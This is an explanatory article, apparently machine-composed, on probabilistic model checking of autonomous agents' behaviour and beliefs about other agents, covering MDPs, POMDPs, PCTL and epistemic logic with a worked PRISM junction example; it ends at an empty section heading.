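# Verifying an agent's behaviour and its beliefs about other agents with model checking over Markov decision processes

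## What is checked when an agent's behaviour and its beliefs about others are verified together?

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to do something. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the system, including chance events and open choices, and writes the requirement in a formal language. A program called a model checker then works out whether the model meets the requirement, or with what probability. It accounts for every run the model allows, whereas a simulation only samples runs and may miss a rare bad one. Parker (2025) names airbags and pacemakers among the applications in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*.

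The system being verified is increasingly an agent, such as a robot or a vehicle, that chooses its own actions among other agents that choose theirs. Its behaviour therefore depends on what it expects them to do. For example, a car pulls out of a side road because it expects a van to give way. The usual check would compute the probability of a collision but ignore the car's expectation. Researchers have extended the check to cover such expectations in several ways. None is standard, but all start from the same few definitions.

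### Markov decision processes and policies

The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it as a tuple (S, s̄, A, δ, AP, L), where:

- S is a finite set of states, and s̄ is the state in which every run starts;
- A is a finite set of actions, some or all of them available in a given state;
- δ is the transition function: if the agent takes action a in state s, then δ(s,a)(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′;
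- AP is a set of labels such as "goal" or "hazard", and L attaches labels to states.

In one example, a robot moves on a grid of six squares. From one of the squares, it can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it reaches the square to the east with probability 0.6 and stays where it was with probability 0.4. The model fixes these probabilities but leaves the choice of direction open. The probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters, including what the agent has come to believe, has to be part of the state.

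Other agents enter an MDP through δ. If vans give way on seven approaches out of ten, the modeller writes 0.7 into the transition function, and the van becomes a piece of the environment with known habits. (Agents with open choices of their own call for a stochastic game, the extension of the MDP to several players.)

A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule for choosing actions in an MDP. It generally maps the whole history to an action or to a probability distribution over actions; a memoryless policy looks only at the current state. Fixing a policy leaves no choices open, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every finite stretch of a run has a definite probability. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. From the start, one action leads to a second state with probability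 0.1 and otherwise leaves the player at the start. From the second state, the player wins with probability 0.8 and drops to a third state with probability 0.2, from which the same action leads back to the start. Under the policy "always take this action", the probability that the player stays at the start once, then advances and wins is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072. The probabilities of all the winning runs add up to 1, because every failure leads to another attempt.

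### Writing a requirement and computing the answer

Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL for short, is a language for requirements on such models. Its central operator, P, puts a bound on the probability of a certain kind of run. Inside it stand temporal operators: F for "eventually", G for "always", X for "in the next state" and U for "until". Three samples, in a simplified form of the notation that the tools accept:

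- `P>=0.8 [ F<=10 goal ]`: the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8.
- `trigger => P>=0.999 [ F<=2 deploy ]`: if the crash sensor has triggered, the airbag deploys within two time steps with probability at least 0.999.
- `Pmax=? [ !hazard U goal ]`: what is the highest probability of reaching the goal with no hazard on the way?

On an MDP, the first formula holds only if it holds under every policy, so verification is a worst-case check. The third formula is, strictly speaking, a query that the tools add to PCTL. It lets the same method be used for design, because the checker can return both the maximum value and the policy that attains it.

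Both uses come down to one calculation, the highest or lowest probability of reaching a set of target states T. Write p(s) for the highest probability from state s. Then

p(s) = 1 if s is in T, and otherwise

p(s) = max over available actions a of Σ δ(s,a)(s′) · p(s′), summing over next states s′.

The value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to. The equations for the lowest probability use min in place of max. The equations can have more than one solution, and the smallest is the correct one. For example, a dead end that loops back to itself gives the equation p(s) = p(s), which any number satisfies.

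Value iteration computes the maximum probability of reaching the target. The checker starts with estimates of 1 for target states and 0 for all others, puts them into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the results as the new estimates, and repeats. After k rounds, each estimate is the best probability of reaching the target within k steps, so the estimates approach the answer from below. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the maximum with a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. In a reduced version with 90 states, a throw of the die sometimes lets the player choose between apple and cherry. In one such state, one choice gives a winning chance of 19/24 and the other 20/27, so the state's value is 19/24. For the full game, with around 22,500 states, the winning probability under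 best play is 0.6314.

For years, tools stopped value iteration once its estimates had almost stopped changing, but estimates can change very slowly for a long time while still far from their limit. Hartmanns and colleagues report that on one deliberately difficult MDP, this rule gave a minimum probability of 0.247 and a maximum of 0.500, where the true values are 1/3 and 2/3. If the target had been a collision, the rule would have understated the worst-case probability by a quarter. Newer variants of value iteration guarantee a stated precision. Linear programming and policy iteration (which improves a policy step by step until no change helps) are exact in theory, but with ordinary floating-point numbers they also gave wrong results on larger versions of the same model. Storm's exact-arithmetic engine gave the right answers but took longer.

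Two free tools, PRISM and Storm, recur throughout this literature. Kwiatkowska and colleagues, who are among PRISM's developers, consider it probably the most widely used. Work on PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998, and PRISM's developers (2024) counted twelve types of model and more than 400 case studies. According to PRISM's download page (2026), version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, adds linear programming for MDPs in one of its engines and can export a policy together with the model that the policy induces. Storm, under development since 2012 and open source since 2017, has a strong record for speed and a large set of Python libraries. Its current version, Storm 1.14.0 (2026), dates from 20 August.

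Neither PRISM nor Storm has a built-in operator for what an agent knows or believes. The core of PRISM's property language has two main operators, P for probabilities and R for expected rewards or costs. Storm supports a longer list of queries, including conditional probabilities and trade-offs between several objectives. Logics with operators for knowledge and belief exist, but *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) lists checking them among the field's open challenges. Anyone who wants to check beliefs must therefore write them into the model or extend the tool.

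### Knowledge and degrees of belief

Checking an agent's beliefs requires a definition of belief, and the literature disagrees on one. Logicians usually begin with knowledge. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. A hen in the yard would always cluck, and a dog would never bark. Each animal may be present or absent, so the yard has four possible states. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears the clucking and can rule out the two states without a hen, but she cannot tell "hen, no dog" from "hen and dog". She therefore knows that there is a hen, but not whether there is a dog.

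Knowledge is therefore never mistaken, because the actual state is always among those the agent cannot rule out, and whatever the agent knows is true in all of them. This keeps the logic simple, but a language with knowledge and no belief cannot express that a car wrongly believed the van would yield. The closest it can express is that the car went ahead without knowing that the van would yield.

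A degree of belief is the probability that an agent assigns to a statement, and it can be high even when the statement is false. The encyclopedia mentions a way to connect degrees of belief with belief, which is to count an agent as believing a statement when the probability it assigns is high enough. Whoever writes the requirement chooses the threshold, and that choice can change the result of a check.

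The standard model for an agent with degrees of belief is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. It adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and a function obs that gives each state its observation. In state s, the agent sees only obs(s). States with the same observation must offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could tell them apart by the actions available. A policy may depend only on past observations and actions. In a version of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' robot example, two squares look alike to the robot, and no memoryless policy can reach the goal while avoiding the hazard. A policy that pushes east twice and then turns south has some chance, because the second push makes it more likely that the robot is in the right square.

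That reasoning is an instance of Bayes' rule. Let b(s) be the probability that the agent currently gives to state s. It takes action a and then observes o. Its new belief is

b′(s′) = (1/N) · Σ b(s) · δ(s,a)(s′), summing over s, if obs(s′) = o, and b′(s′) = 0 otherwise,

where N is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent pushes its old belief through the transition function, strikes out the states that do not fit what it saw, and rescales the rest.

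A belief about another agent is the special case in which the hidden part of the state belongs to that agent. Suppose a van approaching a junction is equally likely to be courteous or pushy, and the car can see only whether the van slows down. In each time step, a courteous van slows with probability 0.8 and a pushy one with probability 0.2, independently of the step before. If the van slows once, the car's belief that it is courteous rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If it slows again, the belief rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. But in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% of all runs, the van is pushy and slows twice, so the car is confident and wrong. The cause is misleading evidence, since the car's reasoning and its model of vans are both correct.

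The starting belief and the history of actions and observations determine the current belief b, so a checker can track b as it explores the model. Treating each possible belief as a state gives the belief MDP, which is fully observable but generally has infinitely many states. No algorithm can settle every case for requirements without a time limit, so tools explore part of the belief MDP and return a lower and an upper bound. Volk and colleagues do this for a version of the orchard game in which somebody secretly steals fruit beforehand. A player who could see everything would win with probability 0.6657, while the bounds for a player who must rely on observations meet at about 0.6599. The two probabilities are close, but computing the second took significantly longer.

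### Behaviour, belief and joint properties

Requirements on an agent that acts among other agents are of three kinds. In the earlier example of the car and the van, let b be the car's current degree of belief that the van is courteous. The model checker treats a condition on b as another label on a state.

A behaviour property concerns what happens in the world, regardless of what the agent believes. For example, `P<=0.001 [ F collision ]` means that the chance of the two vehicles ever colliding is at most one in a thousand.

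A belief property concerns what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is true. For instance, `P>=0.95 [ F<=5 (b>=0.9 | b<=0.1) ]` requires that, in at least 95% of runs, the car becomes confident about the van within five steps, meaning that its belief `b` is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A car can satisfy this property even if the conclusion it reaches is always wrong.

A joint property relates belief to fact or to action. For example, `P<=0.01 [ F (enter & b>=0.9 & pushy) ]` requires that the probability of the car entering the junction while confident that a pushy van is courteous be at most 0.01. If the car watches for two steps and enters only when b is above 0.9, it enters after two slowdowns. The probability is then 0.02, as worked out above, so the requirement fails.

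Could one not check behaviour and belief separately and put the two results side by side? Two sorts of failure would slip through.

Suppose first that the car pulls out in front of a van, sure that its pushy driver will yield, and the driver happens to brake for a dog. Nobody is hurt. If only behaviour is checked, this run counts as a success, just like a run in which the car had judged the driver correctly. But the crossing was safe only because of the dog, and the same car would be dangerous when pushy drivers had no other reason to brake.

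Now suppose that the van has slowed twice, the car has used all the evidence available, and it goes ahead at 94% confidence. The van accelerates and hits it. The behaviour check does register the collision, but in the same column as one caused by a car that knew the van was pushy and went anyway. A separate check on beliefs might show that the car had weighed its evidence properly and still leave it unconnected to the crash. The repair is different in the two cases. The first car needs better sensors or a higher threshold for going ahead, and the second needs a different decision rule. (How far a reasonable belief should count in an agent's favour is a question for the safety argument as a whole.)

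Some invented figures make the gap plain. Two controllers each collide in 1% of runs, and each is at some point falsely confident in 5% of runs:

| Share of runs | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1% | 1% |
| False confidence | 5% | 5% |
| Collision with false confidence | 1% | 0% |
| Collision without false confidence | 0% | 1% |
| False confidence, no collision | 4% | 5% |

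Separate checks yield the first two rows, which are the same for A and B, even though all of A's collisions come with a mistake about the van and none of B's do. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability of both can be anywhere from p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q. Separate results can therefore narrow down the joint probability, sometimes usefully, but they seldom determine it.

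The difficulty is worse on an MDP with open choices, because each query is evaluated under its own worst or best policy. In the orchard game, Volk and colleagues found that a player could collect all the cherries with probability 0.912 by aiming only for that, but with probability 0.773 under the policy they had computed for winning the game. The maximum probabilities of collecting the cherries and of winning are both correct, but that policy does not achieve both. Similarly, the policy with the most collisions and the policy with the most false confidence may be different, so a designer who combines the two maxima may be describing behaviour that no single policy produces. A joint property puts both conditions in a single query, which evaluates them under the same policy.

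A belief about another agent can be put into the model in several ways. The simplest is a state variable. The modeller adds a component such as "expects the van to yield" to every state, writes rules for how it changes, and runs an ordinary model checker. Logics of knowledge need no such variable, because they define what an agent knows by which states it cannot tell apart. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2015) adds probabilities by letting several agents partially observe one Markov chain, with what they know depending on how much of the past they remember. A third approach gives the agent an explicit probability distribution over the hidden physical state, as a POMDP does. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) extends this to another agent's goals and intentions, and makes the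 probabilities depend on the believer's own preferences as well as its observations. If the agent is a program written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (a BDI agent), its beliefs are already stored as data, and a checker can inspect them as the program runs. Finally, nested models give the agent a model of the other agent that has beliefs of its own, perhaps about the first. For example, the car expects the van to yield because it thinks the van expects the car to go. This nesting can in principle continue forever, so the modeller has to choose a depth at which to stop.

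## How does a joint check run on a small example?

If the state includes the agent's belief, we can follow a joint check from model to result. The example and its numbers are invented.

Vehicle A wants to cross the path of vehicle B, which is either yielding and will let A through, or assertive and will not. A cannot see B's type but knows that 80% of vehicles are yielding, so its initial belief that B is yielding is 0.8. A looks at B at most twice. At each look, a yielding B slows with probability 0.9 and an assertive B with probability 0.3, independently of the other look. A goes as soon as its belief reaches 0.9, and gives way if its belief is still lower after the second look.

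### A's beliefs

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here as odds. A starts with odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, that B is yielding. A yielding B is three times as likely to slow as an assertive one, so seeing B slow multiplies the odds by 3. An assertive B is seven times as likely to keep its speed (0.7 against 0.1), so seeing B keep its speed divides the odds by 7. Odds of x to y correspond to a belief of x/(x + y) that B is yielding.

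- "Slows" gives odds of 12 to 1 and a belief of 12/13 = 0.923. A goes.
- "Keeps speed" gives odds of 4 to 7 and a belief of 4/11 = 0.364. A looks again.
- "Keeps speed, slows" gives odds of 12 to 7 and a belief of 12/19 = 0.632. A gives way.
- "Keeps speed" twice gives odds of 4 to 49 and a belief of 4/53 = 0.075. A gives way.

An encounter can therefore end in six ways, with these probabilities:

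| What A sees | A's belief | A's action | B is yielding | B is assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 0.923 | Goes | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Keeps speed, slows | 0.632 | Gives way | 0.072 | 0.042 |
| Keeps speed twice | 0.075 | Gives way | 0.008 | 0.098 |

Each entry is the product of the probabilities along one run. For instance, the probability that B is assertive, keeps its speed and then slows is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.042.

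The table already shows that one odd feature of the design is that the second look never changes what A does. Once B has kept its speed, A would need to see three slowdowns to get back above 0.9, and it has only one look left.

### The model

A state has to record B's type, what A has seen so far and what A has done. It cannot store the belief 0.923 directly, because ordinary variables are either Booleans or integers, according to PRISM's *Modules And Variables*. Instead, the model can store A's observations and compute the belief from them with a formula. The formula can then appear in both the model and the properties, according to PRISM's *Formulas And Labels*.

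```
dtmc

const double prior = 0.8;   // A's starting belief that B is yielding
const double share = 0.8;   // share of vehicles that really are yielding

formula wy = prior * pow(0.9,slows) * pow(0.1,keeps);
formula wa = (1-prior) * pow(0.3,slows) * pow(0.7,keeps);
formula belief = wy / (wy + wa);

module junction
  kind  : [0..2] init 0;   // B: 0 not yet drawn, 1 yielding, 2 assertive
  slows : [0..2] init 0;   // times A has seen B slow
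  keeps : [0..2] init 0;   // times A has seen B keep its speed
  act   : [0..2] init 0;   // A: 0 undecided, 1 goes, 2 gives way

  [] kind=0 -> share:(kind'=1) + 1-share:(kind'=2);
  [] kind=1 & act=0 & belief<0.9 & slows+keeps<2
       -> 0.9:(slows'=slows+1) + 0.1:(keeps'=keeps+1);
  [] kind=2 & act=0 & belief<0.9 & slows+keeps<2
       -> 0.3:(slows'=slows+1) + 0.7:(keeps'=keeps+1);
  [] kind>0 & act=0 & belief>=0.9 -> (act'=1);
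  [] kind>0 & act=0 & belief<0.9 & slows+keeps=2 -> (act'=2);
  [] act>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The model is a Markov chain, declared with the keyword `dtmc`, because A follows a fixed rule and everything else is random. Each command in the module has a condition to the left of the arrow and the possible updates, with their probabilities, to the right. The model has 17 reachable states.

The model has separate constants for what A assumes about other vehicles (`prior`) and what is true of them (`share`), although for now they are equal. The formula for `belief` uses `prior` and the two counts but not `kind`, because A cannot see B's type. PRISM does not enforce this restriction, since any part of a Markov chain or MDP model can read any variable. If `kind` were included in the formula by mistake, A's belief would depend on information A cannot observe, and the results would look misleadingly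 good.

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) uses beliefs as state variables on a larger scale. Its translator turns an agent program into a PRISM model with one variable for each belief and one for the progress of each plan, so a property can refer to any of them. Each belief is true or false rather than a probability. For a mine-hunting boat with ten plans, the MDP had 270,268 states. PRISM took 38 seconds to build it and 2 seconds to answer a query.

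### Four properties

The first property is that A never goes with a belief below 0.9:

`A [ G (act=1 => belief>=0.9) ]`

The opening `A` is PRISM's operator for "on every path", not vehicle A. The property is true. It relates vehicle A's belief to its action and does not include B's type.

The second is the probability that A goes while B is assertive:

`P=? [ F (act=1 & kind=2) ]`

The answer is 0.06, which the checker finds by working backwards, as in any reachability query. If B is assertive, A goes with probability 0.3, and if B is yielding, the event cannot happen. The value at the start is the weighted average 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The formula is written as a behaviour property, without reference to belief. But the first property guarantees that A is at least 90% confident whenever it goes, so 0.06 is also the probability that A goes while wrongly confident.

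The third is the probability that A gives way needlessly, to a B that would have yielded:

`P=? [ F (act=2 & kind=1) ]`

This is 0.072 + 0.008 = 0.08. Without it, a vehicle that never moved would pass every check so far.

The fourth concerns calibration. A's beliefs are calibrated if, among the cases in which it gives a statement probability p, the statement is true in a share p of them. When A goes, its belief is always 0.923, so the question is how often B is yielding in those cases. In a Markov chain this is a ratio of two ordinary queries, which PRISM accepts as a single expression:

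`P=? [ F (act=1 & kind=1) ] / P=? [ F act=1 ]`

The result is 0.72 / 0.78 = 0.923, which matches A's belief. Storm has a dedicated notation for such conditional probabilities. Volk and colleagues used it on the orchard game. The maximum probability of winning is 0.63, but it drops to 0.32 given that the raven gets within one step of the orchard.

A's beliefs must match the frequencies because A applies Bayes' rule with exactly the probabilities that drive the model. As long as `prior` and `share` are equal, the calibration check can only reveal a mistake in the code for the update.

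Calibration also doesn't make A a good driver. If A never looked, kept its belief at 0.8 and always gave way, it would be perfectly calibrated but would give way needlessly in 80% of encounters.

### More assertive vehicles than A expects

Now suppose that half of all vehicles are assertive and nobody has told A. In the model, `share` becomes 0.5 while `prior` stays at 0.8. A's beliefs and its rule for acting are unchanged, but the frequencies are different. PRISM also lets the user leave `share` open and run the same queries over a range of values:

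| Share of vehicles that yield | A goes with belief below 0.9 | A goes, B assertive | A gives way needlessly | B yields when A goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Never | 0.015 | 0.095 | 98.3% |
| 80% (as A assumes) | Never | 0.06 | 0.08 | 92.3% |
| 50% | Never | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% |

The first property still holds in the 50% row, and would hold at any share, because it tests whether A obeys its own rule, which A does. A team that checked only this property would see nothing wrong.

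The probability that A goes in front of an assertive B has risen from 0.06 to 0.15. This check detects the danger but not its cause. A could be reckless, going when it is not confident enough that B will yield, or it could be misinformed. The first property rules out recklessness. The calibration check suggests that A is misinformed, because A is 92.3% confident that B will yield in cases where B yields only 75% of the time.

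Needless waiting has become rarer, falling from 0.08 to 0.05, because there are fewer yielding vehicles for A to misjudge. A still gives way to one in ten of them, so its judgement has not improved.

A's starting belief that 80% of vehicles yield leaves only a thin margin for error, because the true share must be at least 75%. A 90% chance of yielding means odds of 9 to 1. One slowdown multiplies the true odds by 3, so they must be at least 3 to 1, or 75%, before A looks.

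The natural fix is to correct `prior` to 0.5. One slowdown then raises A's belief to only 0.75, so A looks again and goes only after two slowdowns. The probability of going in front of an assertive B drops to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, and the probability of waiting needlessly rises to 0.095. But two slowdowns bring the odds to exactly 9 to 1 and the belief to exactly 0.9, which is the threshold for going. With floating-point numbers, a rounding error in the last digit could decide whether A ever goes. Writing the threshold as a comparison of whole-number odds is safer.

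In the top row of the table, where 95% of vehicles yield, A is underconfident, which is safer but means more needless waiting. Average calibration error does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), which studies monitors that estimate whether a verified model's assumptions hold, describes a trade-off between the two. A monitor with a small average error may still sometimes be overconfident, while a cautious monitor may have a large average error because its estimates are too low.

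Calibration is thus not something A has on its own. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) argues the general point: calibration is a joint property of the predictions and the process that generates the outcomes, and a claim of calibration is incomplete unless it specifies which cases count and under what conditions. Here, the cases are those in which A goes, and the condition is that 80% of vehicles yield. The other numbers depend on the model too. As *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) points out, if the real system's parameters differ from the model's or drift over time, verified properties lose touch with reality. (Methods for checking agents whose models are wrong are a subject in their own right.)

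### Letting the checker choose B's type

If nobody knows the share of assertive vehicles, the modeller can leave B's type open. The keyword `dtmc` becomes `mdp`, and two commands replace the random draw:

```
[yield]  kind=0 -> (kind'=1);
[assert] kind=0 -> (kind'=2);
```

Both are available in the initial state, so a policy must pick one. The policy represents the unknown environment, because A's own rule is still fixed. The query `Pmax=? [ F (act=1 & kind=2) ]` now returns 0.3. The backward calculation is the same as before except at the start, where the checker takes the larger of 0 and 0.3 instead of their weighted average.

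If a share q of vehicles is assertive, the probability is 0.3q, so 0.3 is an upper bound for every possible mix. The bound is pessimistic because it is reached only if every vehicle is assertive. If the keyword were left unchanged, PRISM would treat the model as a Markov chain and choose between overlapping commands uniformly at random. The result would be 0.15, which is the probability for an even mix rather than the upper bound, and the error would be easy to miss because 0.15 is a plausible value.

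The 0.3 is a worst case over B's type only, because an assertive B still slows with probability 0.3 each time A looks. If an assertive B could choose to slow as a bluff, A would go every time and the worst-case probability would be 1.

Calibration needs more care on an MDP. The highest probability that A goes and B is assertive is 0.3, and the highest probability that A goes is 0.9. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/3, but the two maxima come from opposite choices of B's type. If every B is assertive, then B is assertive in all the cases where A goes, so the true maximum is 1. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid the mistake by testing one candidate value λ at a time. To find out whether the conditional probability can be at least λ, their method asks whether some policy that makes the condition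 possible also makes

P(A goes and B is assertive) − λ · P(A goes)

at least zero. This is a single optimisation under a single policy. For an assertive B the expression is 0.3 − 0.3λ, which is never negative for λ up to 1. In general, the method keeps halving the interval that contains the answer. An earlier method sent every run that could no longer meet the condition back to the start, which created loops that value iteration handles badly. On some benchmarks the new method was faster by several orders of magnitude.

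If B's type is left open, anywhere from 0 to 100% of the vehicles A trusts may yield. Worst-case analysis gives a useful bound on the error, but it cannot show whether A is calibrated.

The modeller could instead leave A's decision open and have the checker find the best rule. An ordinary MDP policy sees the whole state, including `kind`, so the checker would return a rule under which A goes exactly when B is yielding, without errors. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) compares this to playing Mastermind against somebody who can see the secret code. A POMDP removes this advantage by limiting A to what it sees in its two looks. The highest probability of a correct decision is then 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the rule with the 0.9 threshold. To reach 0.89, A also has to go after "keeps speed, slows", at a belief of 0.632, which raises the probability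 of going in front of an assertive B from 0.06 to 0.102.

PRISM can't directly check a joint property such as "A goes and B is assertive" in a POMDP, because it accepts only targets that the agent could observe. The manual gives a workaround in an example where a player guesses a hidden number. After the guess, the model records whether it was right in a variable that the player can see, and the property refers to that variable. Showing the player this result is harmless as long as no decision that matters comes later.

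### Longer histories

Seventeen states are easy to check, but the number grows with the length of the history. If A looked 20 times before deciding, it could see 2^20 different sequences, or just over a million. The model above would still be manageable, because it stores only how often B slowed and how often it kept its speed, and there are only 21 possible pairs of these counts after 20 looks.

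Tracking counts instead of full histories works only if the order of the observations doesn't matter. It doesn't matter here because B's type never changes and the observations are independent given that type. If B could lose patience and turn assertive halfway through, a recent slowdown would be stronger evidence about its current type than an early one. Two histories with the same counts could then lead to different beliefs, and the model would have to distinguish them. Bork and colleagues note that a POMDP without cycles always has a finite belief MDP, but that it may be exponentially large.

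The numbers in the beliefs also get longer. After B has kept its speed 20 times, A's odds are 4 to 7^20, and 7^20 has 17 digits. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) shows that the number of digits in the exact fractions can grow in proportion to the length of the history.

Rounding beliefs can change the results. If the model rounded to the nearest tenth, A's belief of 0.923 after one slowdown would become 0.9 and no longer meet a threshold of 0.92. Its belief of 0.973 after two slowdowns would become 1, and Bayes' rule would then keep it at 1 whatever B did next. Junges and colleagues give an example in which dropping a probability of 1/4 from a belief makes the next observation look impossible. They conclude that the error from such pruning has no general limit.

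Open choices make the growth worse. Junges and colleagues use the example of a plane coming in to land while it tracks a maintenance vehicle near the runway through an imperfect sensor. If the model leaves some of the vehicle's movements open, the plane has to keep a set of beliefs about where the vehicle is, instead of just one, to cover the different ways those choices could have gone. They construct models with 2n + 1 states in which this set has 2^n corner points, none of them redundant, so 41 states already give more than a million beliefs. For a single recorded sequence of observations, they avoid tracking the set by computing a conditional probability on an unrolled copy of the model. This takes polynomial time, although the copy grows with every observation.

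## How can a model checker test what an agent knows about other agents?

In the junction model, the engineer had to write a rule for how vehicle A forms its belief. With a logic of knowledge, the engineer instead specifies only which states each agent can tell apart, and the checker computes what each agent knows, including what it knows about other agents' knowledge. *Model Checking Probabilistic Epistemic Logic for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems* (Fu, Turrini and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm for this in systems that contain both chance and open choices.

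### Knowledge from indistinguishable states

Their model extends the MDP to several agents. It keeps the finite set of states S, the initial state and the labels, and adds:

- a set of agents, each with its own actions;
- a transition function T, which gives the probabilities of the next state once all the agents have chosen their actions, which they do simultaneously;
- for each agent i, an indistinguishability relation ∼i, which links the states that i cannot tell apart.

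Each relation divides S into classes. The class [s]_i contains every state that agent i cannot distinguish from s, and agent i must have the same available actions in all of these states. Agent i knows φ in state s, written K_i φ, if φ is true in every state in [s]_i.

In a small invented example, vehicle A is at a junction and is either going or waiting to let vehicle B pass. If A is waiting, it may flash its headlights. B may miss the flash, but if B sees it, B flashes back. A may then miss the reply.

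| State | What has happened | A cannot rule out | B cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is going | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | A is waiting and has not flashed | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | A is waiting and has flashed; B missed it | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | B saw the flash and replied; A missed the reply | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | B saw the flash and replied; A saw the reply | 5 | 4, 5 |

Let `wait` label states 2 to 5. States 4 and 5 are the only states in which B knows that A is waiting, because in states 2 and 3 B cannot rule out state 1, where `wait` is false. In state 5, A also knows that B knows this. In state 4 A does not, because it cannot rule out that B missed the flash.

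Three further operators describe the knowledge of a group G:

- Shared knowledge, E_G φ, means that every member knows φ. A and B share the knowledge that A is waiting in states 4 and 5.
- Distributed knowledge, D_G φ, means that the members would know φ if they pooled their information. For `wait`, it holds in states 2 to 5, because A always knows what A is doing.
- Common knowledge, C_G φ, means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. To test it, the checker follows chains of states in which some member cannot tell each state from the next. From state 5, B's uncertainty leads to 4, A's leads from 4 to 3, and B's leads from 3 to 1, where A is going. `wait` is therefore not common knowledge in any state.

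Another round of flashing would add a layer of knowledge but leave the chain back to state 1 intact. This is the coordinated attack problem, in which several parties must agree on a joint action within a fixed number of rounds even though any message may get lost. No deterministic algorithm solves it, but a randomized one by Varghese and Lynch limits the probability of disagreement to 1/R over R rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, prove that this limit is the best possible. They also show that the "information level" each party tracks corresponds to a number of layers of "everybody knows that everybody knows".

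### Writing properties in PETL

Probabilistic epistemic temporal logic, or PETL, combines these four operators with PCTL. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) Carla Delgado and Mario Benevides introduced it in 2009 under the name K-PCTL. Here are three formulas about the junction, in roughly the notation of the later tool:

- `P>=0.95 [ F K{B} wait ]`: with probability at least 0.95, B eventually comes to know that A is waiting.
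- `P<=0.01 [ F (enter_B & !K{B} wait) ]`: the probability that B ever enters the junction without knowing that A is waiting is at most 0.01.
- `P<=0.05 [ F (stuck & K{A} !K{B} wait) ]`: the probability of a standstill in which A knows that B does not know that A is waiting is at most 0.05.

The nested part of the last formula, `K{A} !K{B} wait`, is true in states 1 and 2. In state 1, A is going, so B cannot know that A is waiting. State 2 should worry a designer because A is waiting and knows that B cannot tell, but has not flashed. In state 3, B doesn't know either, but A can't be sure of that, so the formula is false.

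The order of the knowledge and probability operators changes what a formula means. Ramesh and Rao (2022), in *Statistical Model Checking for Probabilistic Temporal Epistemic Logics*, use the example of an online shop that delivers successfully 95% of the time. The formula `K{customer} P>=0.9 [ X delivered ]` is true because the customer knows the odds, although she does not know whether her own parcel will arrive. Reversing the operators gives `P>=0.9 [ X K{customer} delivered ]`, which means that, with probability at least 0.9, she will know at the next step that the parcel has been delivered.

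In PETL, K depends only on the current state, so anything an agent remembers has to be part of the state. K also ignores the policies in use. Suppose that A always flashes when it waits and that B never misses a flash. Anyone who knew A's policy could infer from the absence of a flash that A is going. But B cannot know this in PETL, because state 2 remains in the model even if A's policy never leads there. PETL can therefore understate what a well-informed agent would know. This is a cautious error when the requirement is that B should know something, but if the requirement is to keep something secret from B, the check can pass even though B could infer the secret.

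### Why policies must be uniform

In a simple example, a van approaches in fog from the left or the right with probability 1/2 each. A car has to pull over to one side without seeing the van, and they collide if it picks the van's side. Whichever side the car picks, the probability of a collision is 0.5. An ordinary MDP check, however, covers every policy, including those that choose a side based on where the van is. It returns a maximum collision probability of 1 and a minimum of 0, although no driver could follow the policies that produce these values without seeing the van. The maximum would give an engineer verifying the car a false alarm, and the minimum would wrongly suggest to an engineer designing it that the car can always avoid a collision.

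A uniform policy prevents an agent from acting on information it doesn't have. If two histories contain the same actions and, step by step, states that the agent can't tell apart, the policy must choose the same action after both. With several agents, each policy must be uniform with respect to the states its own agent can't tell apart, so agent A cannot act on something that only agent B can see. Delgado and Benevides let the P operator range over all policies, which makes PETL no harder to check than PCTL. Fu and colleagues restrict the operator to uniform policies.

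If policies can use unlimited memory, that restriction makes the problem undecidable, even for a single agent. The algorithm therefore considers only memoryless uniform policies, which assign one fixed action to each class of indistinguishable states. This excludes some sensible behaviour, such as the robot pushing east twice and then turning south. It also weakens the guarantee, because an agent with memory has more policies available and may be able to cause a collision with a higher probability than the computed maximum. The engineer can add limited memory to the state, such as a count of the looks so far, but this makes the model larger. The policies are also deterministic, so if an agent tosses a coin to choose an action, the model must include the coin toss.

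### The algorithm

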